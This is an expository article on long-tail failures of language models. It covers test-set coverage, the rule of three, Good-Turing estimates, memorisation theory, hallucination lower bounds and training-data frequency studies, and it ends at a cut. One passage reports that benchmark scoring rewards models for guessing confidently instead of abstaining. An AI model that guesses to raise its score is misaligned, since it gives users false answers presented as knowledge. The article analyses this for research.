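# Long-Tail Failures of Language Models and the Coverage of Test Sets

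## What the long tail is and what a test set can see of it

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train such models on enormous collections of writing, mostly from the web, and check them with test sets, which are fixed lists of questions or tasks with some method of marking the replies. The long tail is the many kinds of input or fact that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the whole. The head is the few common kinds, such as questions about the capital of France. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), the tail includes languages with little text online, such as Amharic and Sepedi, as well as rare diseases, the procedural rules of lower courts, and the history of places whose records were digitized late.

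Research on the long tail often claims that language models do worse on tail content. It also often claims that test sets contain mostly head content, so tail failures go unnoticed until users run into them. Neither claim implies the other, and both depend on what "rare" means and on how much a sample of a given size can reveal.

### Next-token prediction and Zipf's law

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a whole text:

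p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

where the upright bar means "given". During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next in the training text. The quantity it raises is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of that product. As *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out, this amounts to shrinking the mismatch between the model's distribution and that of the training text. The objective takes no account of whether a sentence is true, or whether anybody will ever need it. Models match overall word frequencies first. The finer dependence of words on their context comes later and only in part, especially in the long tail.

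Words and facts both occur with very unequal frequency. Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, is the observation that the word at rank r in a frequency list occurs roughly 1/r times as often as the most common word. In the Brown Corpus, which contains about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The law predicts about 23,300 occurrences of "and", so the fit is rough. Badhe and colleagues similarly describe the frequencies of facts in web text as approximately a power law, with a few facts repeated constantly and most appearing seldom.

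If a body of text mentions a million different facts and their frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, the most common fact accounts for 6.9% of all mentions, and the thousand most common account for 52%. The remaining 999,000 facts make up the other 48%, even though each is so rare that removing it alone would make no visible difference. The rarest appears about seven times in every hundred million mentions.

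Counts from real corpora have this shape. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) searched Dolma, an openly published 11-terabyte training corpus, for the English names of people, places and other entities in a large public database. About two-thirds of the entities appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times. In *LMEnt* (2025), a smaller research corpus drawn from Wikipedia, about 13,000 entities have more than a thousand linked mentions, while about 3.2 million have ten or fewer.

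### Three meanings of "rare"

Badhe and colleagues found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. *TailNLG* (2026), a test of how well models turn database entries about obscure entities into sentences, reports the same of "long-tail entities". Researchers instead use three working measures: how often something occurs in the training data, how much probability a model gives it, and how often people bring it up when they use a model.

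Counting occurrences in the training data is the most direct measure, but developers of most commercial models do not publish the data, so outsiders cannot count them. Counting takes care even when the data are open. For example, "us" is an alias for the United States, so a naive search would count every "us" in the corpus as a mention of the country. Many researchers therefore use a substitute, such as the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. He and colleagues object that such sources typically account for less than a tenth of a model's training text.

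Measuring rarity by likelihood requires no access to the training data. *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (Godbole and Jia, 2022), for instance, treats a sentence as rare if an existing language model gives it a low log-likelihood. This works even for sentences that have never occurred before, which all have a count of zero. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about a pond in a Montreal park filled to the brim with Diet Coke. Presumably neither that sentence nor a random string of half-words has ever appeared in print, but any English speaker would call the sentence far more probable.

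A text's likelihood falls with length, because each additional token multiplies it by another number below one. A dull sentence of thirty tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a likelihood of 10⁻³⁰. A bizarre sentence of six tokens, each with probability 0.001, has a likelihood of 10⁻¹⁸ and so looks a trillion times more common. Researchers can correct for length, but a more serious problem is that a model's probabilities may be wrong for rare text in particular. To test this, LeBrun and colleagues trained a model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from that language and compared the two sets of probabilities. The new models gave too little probability to genuine sentences of the language, with a larger shortfall for rarer sentences, and too much to ill-formed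 strings. More training data narrowed the gap but did not close it. These models were very small by present standards, so the size of the error in current ones is unknown. Even so, likelihood looks safer for ranking texts from common to rare than for estimating how often they occur.

A request is rare in use when people seldom send it to a model. Anthropic (2026) sorted a sample of February 2026 conversations with its Claude models into the occupational tasks of a US government classification. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations on its consumer service, down from 24% three months earlier. The other 81% were spread across a long list of less common tasks. Nearly all of those tasks had appeared in earlier samples, so at this level of detail the tail consists mostly of familiar tasks that are individually uncommon. The categories are too broad to show rare requests such as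 a particular question about a particular village.

The three measures overlap. For example, language models give lower probability per token to the entities that *TailNLG* classes as long-tail because their Wikidata entries are sparse. But the overlap weakens among the rarest entities, where it matters most. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion training tokens of the OLMo models, whose data are public. They compared the counts with nearly ten years of Wikipedia pageviews, a reasonable stand-in for public interest. Across all 2,000 entities, the rank correlation averaged 0.76, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Among the least-mentioned entities, it averaged 0.10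 and was slightly negative for places.

Part of that contrast comes from the sample's design. For each type of entity, the sample holds the 200 least-mentioned and the 200 most-mentioned, with nothing in between. Almost any measure of fame will separate those two groups, which raises the overall correlation, while the narrow range of counts within the bottom group lowers its correlation. Still, when the researchers had the OLMo models judge which of two obscure entities was more popular, the resulting order had a correlation of about 0.3 with the training counts in that same narrow range. Pageviews therefore do seem to stop tracking training frequency among the least-mentioned entities.

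Even common topics and tasks can appear at very different rates in training data and in use. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) compares the biggest web sources in C4, a widely used training corpus, with 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public log of people talking to ChatGPT. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens from those sources, yet fewer than 1% of the queries seemed to concern news. Over 30% of the conversations asked for creative writing, so a request to write a poem or continue a fantasy role-play is common in use, though such writing is scarce in the web data. WildChat's users came through a site for machine-learning developers in 2023 and 2024, so they are not a representative sample of the public. A model may also draw on news text to answer a question that nobody would label as news. The exact shares deserve little weight, but the mismatch is too large for these caveats alone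 to explain.

### Failure rate and failure share

The failure rate of a group of inputs is the probability that the model fails on an input from that group. The group's failure share is the fraction of all failures that come from it. A group with a high failure rate can still have a small failure share if the group is small, which people easily overlook.

Suppose 90% of the queries a model receives are of common kinds, and it fails on 1% of them. The other 10% are of rare kinds, and it fails on 20% of those. Out of 1,000 queries, the model fails on 9 of the 900 common ones and 20 of the 100 rare ones. Its overall error rate is 2.9%, and rare queries account for 69% of the failures. An overall score of 97.1% correct does not show the high failure rate on rare queries or their share of the failures.

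If the rare group shrinks to 1% of queries and both failure rates stay the same, then out of 1,000 queries, 990 are common and produce about 10 failures, while 10 are rare and produce 2. The model is still twenty times as likely to fail on a rare query, but five out of six failures now come from common ones. A rare group produces most of the failures only if the ratio of its failure rate to the common group's exceeds the ratio of common queries to rare ones. A group that makes up a tenth of queries would have to fail more than 9 times as often as the common group, and one that makes up a hundredth would have to fail more than 99 times as often.

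An experiment can show that models do worse on rare inputs, but finding where most failures come from also requires knowing the mix of queries in use and choosing a cutoff between head and tail. There is no natural cutoff, so the share of failures attributed to either group depends partly on where the researcher set it.

Failures can also be concentrated in a few inputs that are no rarer than the rest. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, took school arithmetic problems and generated about 100,000 variants of each by swapping names and numbers, with every combination equally likely. On a problem about a juggler's golf balls, about 82% of one small open model's failures involved the fraction 2/7, which was no rarer in the test than the other fractions. A large share of failures on a small set of inputs is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a long-tail effect.

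### A test set as a sample

The authors of a test set take n items from some source, run the model on them, and treat the result as a guide to how the model will do on everything else from that source. Say the model fails on a fraction p of what the source holds. One item chosen at random passes with probability 1 − p. If the authors choose the items independently, all n pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

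If a model fails once in every 10,000 uses on average, a test of 1,000 items has about a 90% chance of containing no failures (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). At the same rate, a service with a million uses a day would produce about 100 failures daily.

| Failure rate | Chance of no failure in 1,000 items | Chance of no failure in 10,000 items | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | 1,000 |
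| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 10 |

A million uses a day is modest compared with ChatGPT, which by mid-2025 was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A failure that occurs in one message in a million would then happen about 2,500 times a day, and a test of 1,000 items would miss it 99.9% of the time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, and they forecast rare failures from small samples.

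The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. The limit is the value of p that leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failure in n trials, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation for the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is called the rule of three. A thousand items without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 items without a failure.

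*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on certifying the risk of AI agents, traces bounds from zero failures back to work published in 1934. Drug safety researchers have relied on the rule for decades, because a side effect that no trial participant suffered may still turn up after the drug goes on sale. In that literature, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* stresses the need to ask how thoroughly investigators looked, because a report of no events is only as reliable as the method used to detect them. A test set has the same weakness if its automatic marking passes subtly wrong answers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 100 of the 1,000 clean items are of rare kinds, the limit on the failure rate for those kinds is 3/100, or 3%, ten times the limit for the whole test.

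The calculation needs the true n, which published results do not always include. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. In a Google report on Gemini, the model had between 5 and 30 attempts at each challenge, and the challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Neither the number of runs nor the number of attempts can serve as n, because the formula assumes a fresh, independent draw each time. A thousand runs of one task are good evidence about that task but almost none about any other. If a developer reports 0% with no denominator, a reader cannot apply the rule.

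Measuring how often a rare failure occurs is even harder than catching one. If a model fails with probability p, the standard error of the failure rate observed over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is small, n must therefore be about p divided by the square of the acceptable standard error. Kim and colleagues calculate that for a model that fails once in 100,000 runs, estimating the failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about ten million runs.

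### Too few items, or the wrong ones

The discussion so far assumes that test items come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues distinguish between test sets that miss a failure because they are too small and those that miss it because their items come from a different distribution than the queries after release. The two problems have different remedies, but the score alone doesn't distinguish them, since both produce a reassuring result.

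The earlier model fails on 1% of common queries and 20% of the rare tenth, so its overall failure rate is 2.9%. A test that contains only common kinds of question would give an expected estimate of 1%. Increasing the test from 1,000 items to 100,000 reduces the standard error from about 0.3 percentage points to about 0.03, but the expected estimate stays at 1%. The larger test would find roughly 1,000 failures, none of them from the rare queries that account for 69% of failures in use.

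Total absence is the extreme case. Suppose instead that the rare kinds make up 1% of the test items rather than 10%. The expected error is then 1.19%. A test with ten times as many items will contain as many rare failures as a test of the original size that included the rare kinds at 10%, and a developer who reads through the failures one by one may spot the pattern. But the reported error stays at 1.19% however long the test grows. Correcting it requires either different items or reweighting the existing ones by how common each kind is in use, which is possible only if someone knows those shares.

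Such a test lacks coverage, which is how much of the range of inputs met in use, and of the failures found there, a test set contains. Coverage is easy to confuse with size because size is the number people publish. Coverage also declines as use changes. In the Anthropic data, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026 while personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. A test drawn from the November conversations would have had the wrong mix by February. Jones and colleagues similarly point out that data from beta tests, the limited trial releases that developers use to collect realistic queries, bring a test closer to real use but do not keep up with changes in that use.

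## Mathematical arguments that rare cases are learned badly

A model's training set is a sample, so it misses some facts, just as a test set does. A simple count within the sample gives a rough estimate of how often the missed facts will come up later, even though nobody can list them. Several theorems about learning build on this count. Under stated assumptions, they give a minimum error rate for a program that learns from examples, which depends on how much of the data is rare.

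### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 statements at random from a large body of text, and 2,000 of them are singletons, meaning that each states a fact found nowhere else in the sample. The missing mass of the sample is the total probability of all the facts that did not appear in it. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of singletons divided by the sample size:

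missing mass ≈ 2,000 / 10,000 = 20%

If the researcher draws another statement, there is about a one in five chance that it states a fact the sample does not contain.

Facts inside the sample can measure what lies outside it because each statement can be checked against the other 9,999. If the statement is a singleton, its fact does not appear among the others and would be new to someone who had seen only those. Repeating this check for all 10,000 statements turns up a new fact 2,000 times. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) describes each check as a crude leave-one-out estimate, and the Good-Turing estimate is their average.

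The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked at Britain's codebreaking centre, Bletchley Park, in the 1940s. Geneticists now use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes to sequence to explain a given share of genetic variation, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

The estimate is accurate in absolute terms but can be poor in relative terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, so the typical error with 10,000 observations is at most 0.8 percentage points. If only two of the 10,000 statements were singletons, the estimate would be 0.02%, and an error of 0.8 percentage points would be about forty times as large. No method keeps the relative error small for every distribution, as *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme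 for occupancy counts* (2014) points out, so a very small missing mass is hard to estimate precisely without further assumptions.

### Why a classifier has to memorise single examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used singletons to explain a puzzle about classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to label new items. Classifiers based on deep learning typically reproduce 95–100% of the labels in their training data, including mistaken labels and those of very unusual examples, yet often get only 50–80% of new items right. Feldman proved that on long-tailed data a classifier must fit its training labels this closely to come near the best possible accuracy, although the standard theory treats such close fitting as a fault. He counts a label as memorised if the classifier gets the example right after training on it, but would probably get it wrong if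 that one example were missing from the training data.

His model treats data as a mixture of many small subpopulations. Bird photographs, for instance, include many species, shown close up, in foliage or against the sky. The learner is not given the frequency of each subpopulation beforehand. For many of them, it also cannot predict the label until it has trained on an example.

In one distribution that Feldman uses to illustrate the argument, half of the data comes from 500 moderately rare subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a thousand. The other half comes from 500,000 extremely rare ones, each with a frequency of one in a million. On average, about 184 of the moderately rare subpopulations and 500 of the extremely rare ones will appear exactly once in a training set of 1,000 examples.

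Memorising the label of one moderately rare singleton makes the classifier right on 0.1% of future data. Memorising all 184 of them covers about 18%, while memorising the 500 extremely rare singletons covers only 0.05%. But the learner cannot tell the two groups apart, because a single example doesn't show how common its subpopulation is. It must therefore either memorise all 684 labels or guess on about 18% of future data that it could have got right.

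Feldman's theorem turns this into a formula. In the case of singletons,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the classifier gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency of a subpopulation picked at random and n is the number of training examples, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

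where E means the average over subpopulations. In the example with 1,000 training items, τ₁ is about 0.27/n.

For a Zipf distribution over 50,000 subpopulations and a training set of 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that about 17% of the examples are singletons and that τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a classifier that merely guesses on singletons is wrong on 90% of them, which puts its error about 7 percentage points above the minimum (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9). The minimum is about 15% because, by the Good-Turing estimate, about 17% of new items come from subpopulations absent from the training set, where even the best possible classifier has to guess.

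Not memorising single examples adds more error when more of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Suppose five common subpopulations, each making up 10% of the data, replace the 500 moderately rare ones in the earlier example. The training set still contains about 500 singletons, and its missing mass is still about 50%. But every singleton now comes from an extremely rare subpopulation, so ignoring them all adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the error rate. A tail made up only of extremely rare subpopulations still causes many errors, but memorising single examples barely reduces them.

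Feldman points to differentially private training as evidence for the theory. This kind of training limits the influence of any one example and so prevents memorisation of individual labels. In one comparison he cites, it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers. Other researchers found that the extra mistakes of privately trained classifiers fall on outliers and atypical examples. This fits the theory, though private training may also lose accuracy for other reasons. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory directly on image classifiers and found that removing memorised examples from the training data reduced accuracy significantly.

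The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to typical datasets. The proofs assume that a learner can do no better than guess on an unseen subpopulation, which is a strong assumption because real subpopulations share features. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory in that direction, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, memorisation helps more than Feldman's formula implies, and models have a better chance on rare cases they haven't seen.

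### Singletons and invented facts

A language model can make a plausible but false statement, called a hallucination, about something absent from its training data, whereas a classifier would only mislabel it. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that certain models will hallucinate even if every statement in their training data is true.

Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern predicts. One of their examples is a sentence about somebody eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523, by contrast, is systematic, because a model can learn the rule behind it without having seen the two numbers together.

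The proof also requires the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to language models by comparing the model's probabilities with frequencies in real text. If a model produces each of a group of statements with probability z, those statements should have an average frequency of z in the text its training data was drawn from.

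Suppose the singletons in the training data imply a missing mass of 20%, meaning that about 20% of the statements in new text from the same source will be facts that the training data lacked. Under the theorem's assumptions, a calibrated model assigns at least roughly 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen. Nothing in the training data shows which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

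The simplest form of the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated, and n is the number of training documents. With 10,000 documents, the last term is 7 percentage points. If the singleton share is 20% and falsehoods are so numerous that their term is effectively zero, the floor is 13% minus miscalibration.

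Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the documents are independent draws, that the model generates text without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They expect messier conditions to make hallucination more common in general, but concede that some features of real text, such as documents with several facts, might lower the minimum rate.

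The minimum rate of hallucination under the bound depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches state something found nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. References to books and articles usually appear in many places, so few are singletons and the minimum is close to zero. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations, and a US court fined lawyers $5,000 over a filing that cited invented cases. Kalai and Vempala therefore look for other causes of invented references, such as a model's limited capacity to store facts.

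### From generating text to classifying it

Kalai and Vempala's first proof did not include questions put to the model or the option of answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) added both in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They open by describing a test in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

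Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. Imagine an exam in which the model must mark statements as valid or as errors. Half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are picked evenly from the E possible errors. The model marks a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E. Apart from two corrections that are usually small,

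rate of errors when generating text ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in the exam

The model can make two kinds of mistake in the exam:

- **It marks an error as valid.** Suppose it does this for k of the errors. Each has a chance of 1/(2E) of coming up in the exam, so together they add k/(2E) to the rate of exam mistakes. But the model gives each one a probability above 1/E, so when generating text it produces them at a rate above k/E, which is twice as much.
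- **It marks a valid statement as an error.** Suppose such statements make up a fraction m of the training text, so that they add m/2 to the rate of exam mistakes. A calibrated model gives about m of its probability to statements at or below the 1/E threshold. Valid statements can absorb very little of that, since each gets at most 1/E and there are far fewer of them than errors. So nearly all of m goes to errors, which is again twice as much.

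The two corrections are the ratio of valid statements to errors and the model's miscalibration at the threshold. For the birthday of somebody who never appears in the training data, answers on the exam are close to random guesses, so about half are wrong. Nearly all the birthdays that the model generates for such people are false.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a floor that again depends on singletons. With a probability of at least 99%,

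error rate ≥ singleton share − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where N is the number of training examples. A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, so the second term is only about half a percentage point. The term with N is large unless the training set is too. The table gives the floors from both papers for a singleton share of 20%, before subtracting miscalibration.

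| Training examples | 2023 bound, if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts | 2025 bound, for birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.0% | no floor |
| 1 million | 19.3% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 19.9% | 18.0% |

The 2023 bound gives no floor for birthdays at this level of confidence, because 300/364 is 82%, far more than the singleton share.

The 18% is an average that assumes questions come up as often as they do in the training text. If users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, the error rate can be higher. The floor applies to any model design and training method that meet the assumptions, which no experiment on particular models could establish. But it cannot be used to predict which birthdays a particular model will get wrong, or how far the model's error rate exceeds the floor. Outsiders also cannot work out the floor for most commercial models, because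 the training data are unpublished. Miscalibration is hard to measure too, and Kalai and Vempala admit that computing their version of it is intractable for many models.

### Testing the bound and escaping it

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 bound on models small enough to control completely. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. A hallucination rate of half the singleton share is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

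Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose. They trained T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. The model became overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, repetition at the end increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. The direction of the main result supports the theory, but the strength of the relationship varied so much between models that they decided against using the bound as an equation to predict hallucination rates.

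A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. If it always answers "I don't know", it makes no errors, but it is badly miscalibrated, since ordinary text rarely consists of that reply. Kalai and colleagues use this point to argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, contrary to the popular claim that it is inevitable in general. Base models have been through only pretraining, the first stage of training on a large body of text. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model replies, can move a model in that direction, but doing so makes it less well calibrated.

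Kalai and colleagues blame the slow progress on how tests are scored. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. For example, if the penalty is nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

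The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that can look facts up with a search engine, because it covers only systems whose information about the facts comes entirely from the training examples. Even a database built entirely from the training data can help with facts that the model was trained on but failed to store. However, training a model to score well on ordinary tests still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

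Giving up calibration does not by itself make a model produce fewer false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replaced calibration with a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the share of a model's output that does not appear in its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that facts are sparse and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, nearly all of that new output is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. For example, if 10% of a model's statements are new and possible falsehoods outnumber facts a million to one, then with 99% confidence at least 9.99% of its statements are false. More training data does not lower this share unless the model also produces fewer new statements.

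This strong conclusion depends heavily on the framework's assumptions. Das and Srivastava point out that the framework has no notion of truth based on meaning. A statement counts as a fact only if it can occur in the source of the training data, so a correct sentence that could never have appeared there counts as a hallucination. Their experiments also used only simple models that choose each word from the few words before it. They suggest that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new statements. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes to Karbasi and colleagues the related result that a program cannot learn to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone, but can once experts supply labelled errors.

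### Facts with a pattern, and facts seen only a few times

The singleton bounds have little bearing on reasoning. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Since the two models probably had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a weakness in DeepSeek-V3 rather than a missing fact. They also list unusual questions as a source of error, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, but derive no lower bound on errors for them.

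The singleton bounds also do not cover conduct, such as whether a model follows instructions or deceives its user. The reduction to classification holds for any set of outputs that someone chooses to count as errors, including misconduct. But it gives a number only if the rate of exam mistakes is known, and a count of singletons does not provide that rate outside arbitrary facts.

Even for arbitrary facts, the bounds show that errors are unavoidable only on facts that never appeared in training. Singletons, the facts that appeared exactly once, serve only to estimate how common those unseen facts are, and the bounds do not prove that a model gets singletons wrong. Kalai and Vempala showed that their lower bound could not be much higher by constructing a calibrated model that reproduces every training fact, including the singletons, and errs only on unseen ones. Feldman's best possible classifier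 also gets every singleton right.

The claim that real models also do badly on facts they have seen a few times needs a further premise about how models store or learn facts. One possible premise is that models have limited capacity. Badhe and colleagues describe another, in which each appearance of a fact in training pushes the model slightly towards it, so the average push is proportional to the fact's frequency. Later adjustments for common material can then overwrite what the model learned from a rare fact. This mechanism is plausible, but they give no theorem for how many times a fact must appear before a model can reliably recall it.

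## Studies that count how often a fact appears in training data

When developers publish a model's training data, researchers can count the documents that contain a fact and then ask the model about it. Since 2022, studies that do this have found that models answer more accurately when more documents contain the fact. Newer work suggests that the strongest models have stored many rare facts but fail to produce them when asked. Researchers had at first taken the lower accuracy on rare facts to mean that models had never stored most of them.

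### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) carried out one of the first large counts in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used entity linking software, which matches each name in a text to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every training document that mentions both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took a 128-core machine about three weeks.

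The largest open model tested, BLOOM-176B, has 176 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. Counts of documents that mention only the subject or only the answer predicted accuracy less well, and did not correlate with it among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

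The counts are noisy. Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. If that proportion holds for rare facts, there is about a 30% chance (0.67³) that none of the documents for a question with three counted documents gives the answer. Some of the low accuracy on rare facts may therefore come from facts that were missing from the training data, which are the facts that the theoretical lower bounds on error apply to.

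Questions about rare facts might also be harder for reasons unrelated to training. To check, Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people answered the same kind of question when given the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. This makes confusing wording an unlikely explanation for the models' poor results, although people, unlike the models, did not have to recall the answers.

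The study's strongest evidence comes from retraining. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 web corpus. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document counted for those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining 70% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many documents. On questions that originally had few, both models did about equally badly. So the documents about common facts cause the correct answers. But the experiment compared the original counts only with zero, so it cannot show how much ten more documents about a rare fact would improve a model's answers.

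*NanoKnow* (2026) found the same basic pattern in newer open data. It tested nanochat, a small open model, on questions sorted by how many training documents contained the answer. Accuracy was more than twice as high when the answer appeared in more than fifty documents as when it appeared in one to five.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in arithmetic, where a model could in principle follow a rule. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, got 36% of multiplications right after seeing two worked examples. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth. On addition, where it got 88% right, the gap was 17 points. Even the least common of these numbers appeared millions of times in the training data. Common numbers tend to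 be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply and could account for part of the gap.

### Bigger models and looking things up

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents rose linearly with the logarithm of BLOOM's size. They extended the line and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match human accuracy. The paper's introduction gives a figure of about 10¹⁵, a thousand times lower. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the sizes of the models tested and assume that models improve only by growing larger.

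Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, were more pessimistic about the benefit of model size. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular each question's subject was. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 20 billion parameters got 16% right and the larger GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. *LMEnt* reports a similar pattern in much smaller models, with 170 million to a billion parameters, all trained on the same Wikipedia text. The larger ones did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size had little effect below that.

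These results are hard to reconcile fully with the steady gains that Kandpal and colleagues saw. The studies used different questions and different cutoffs between rare and common. PopQA also includes relationships that a model can guess. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high and had no clear link with popularity, probably because names give clues. Accuracy on questions about film directors, which are harder to guess, depended heavily on popularity.

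Both teams found that models do much better on rare facts when they can look them up. Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, and accuracy was then slightly higher for rare facts than for common ones, as it was for people. Mallen and colleagues used an ordinary search system, which does not always find the right paragraph. With search, a model of 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 without search on questions about the least popular subjects. For popular subjects, however, a misleading paragraph could make a large model answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right. Mallen and colleagues therefore used search only for unpopular subjects, which improved accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

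### A formula for recall

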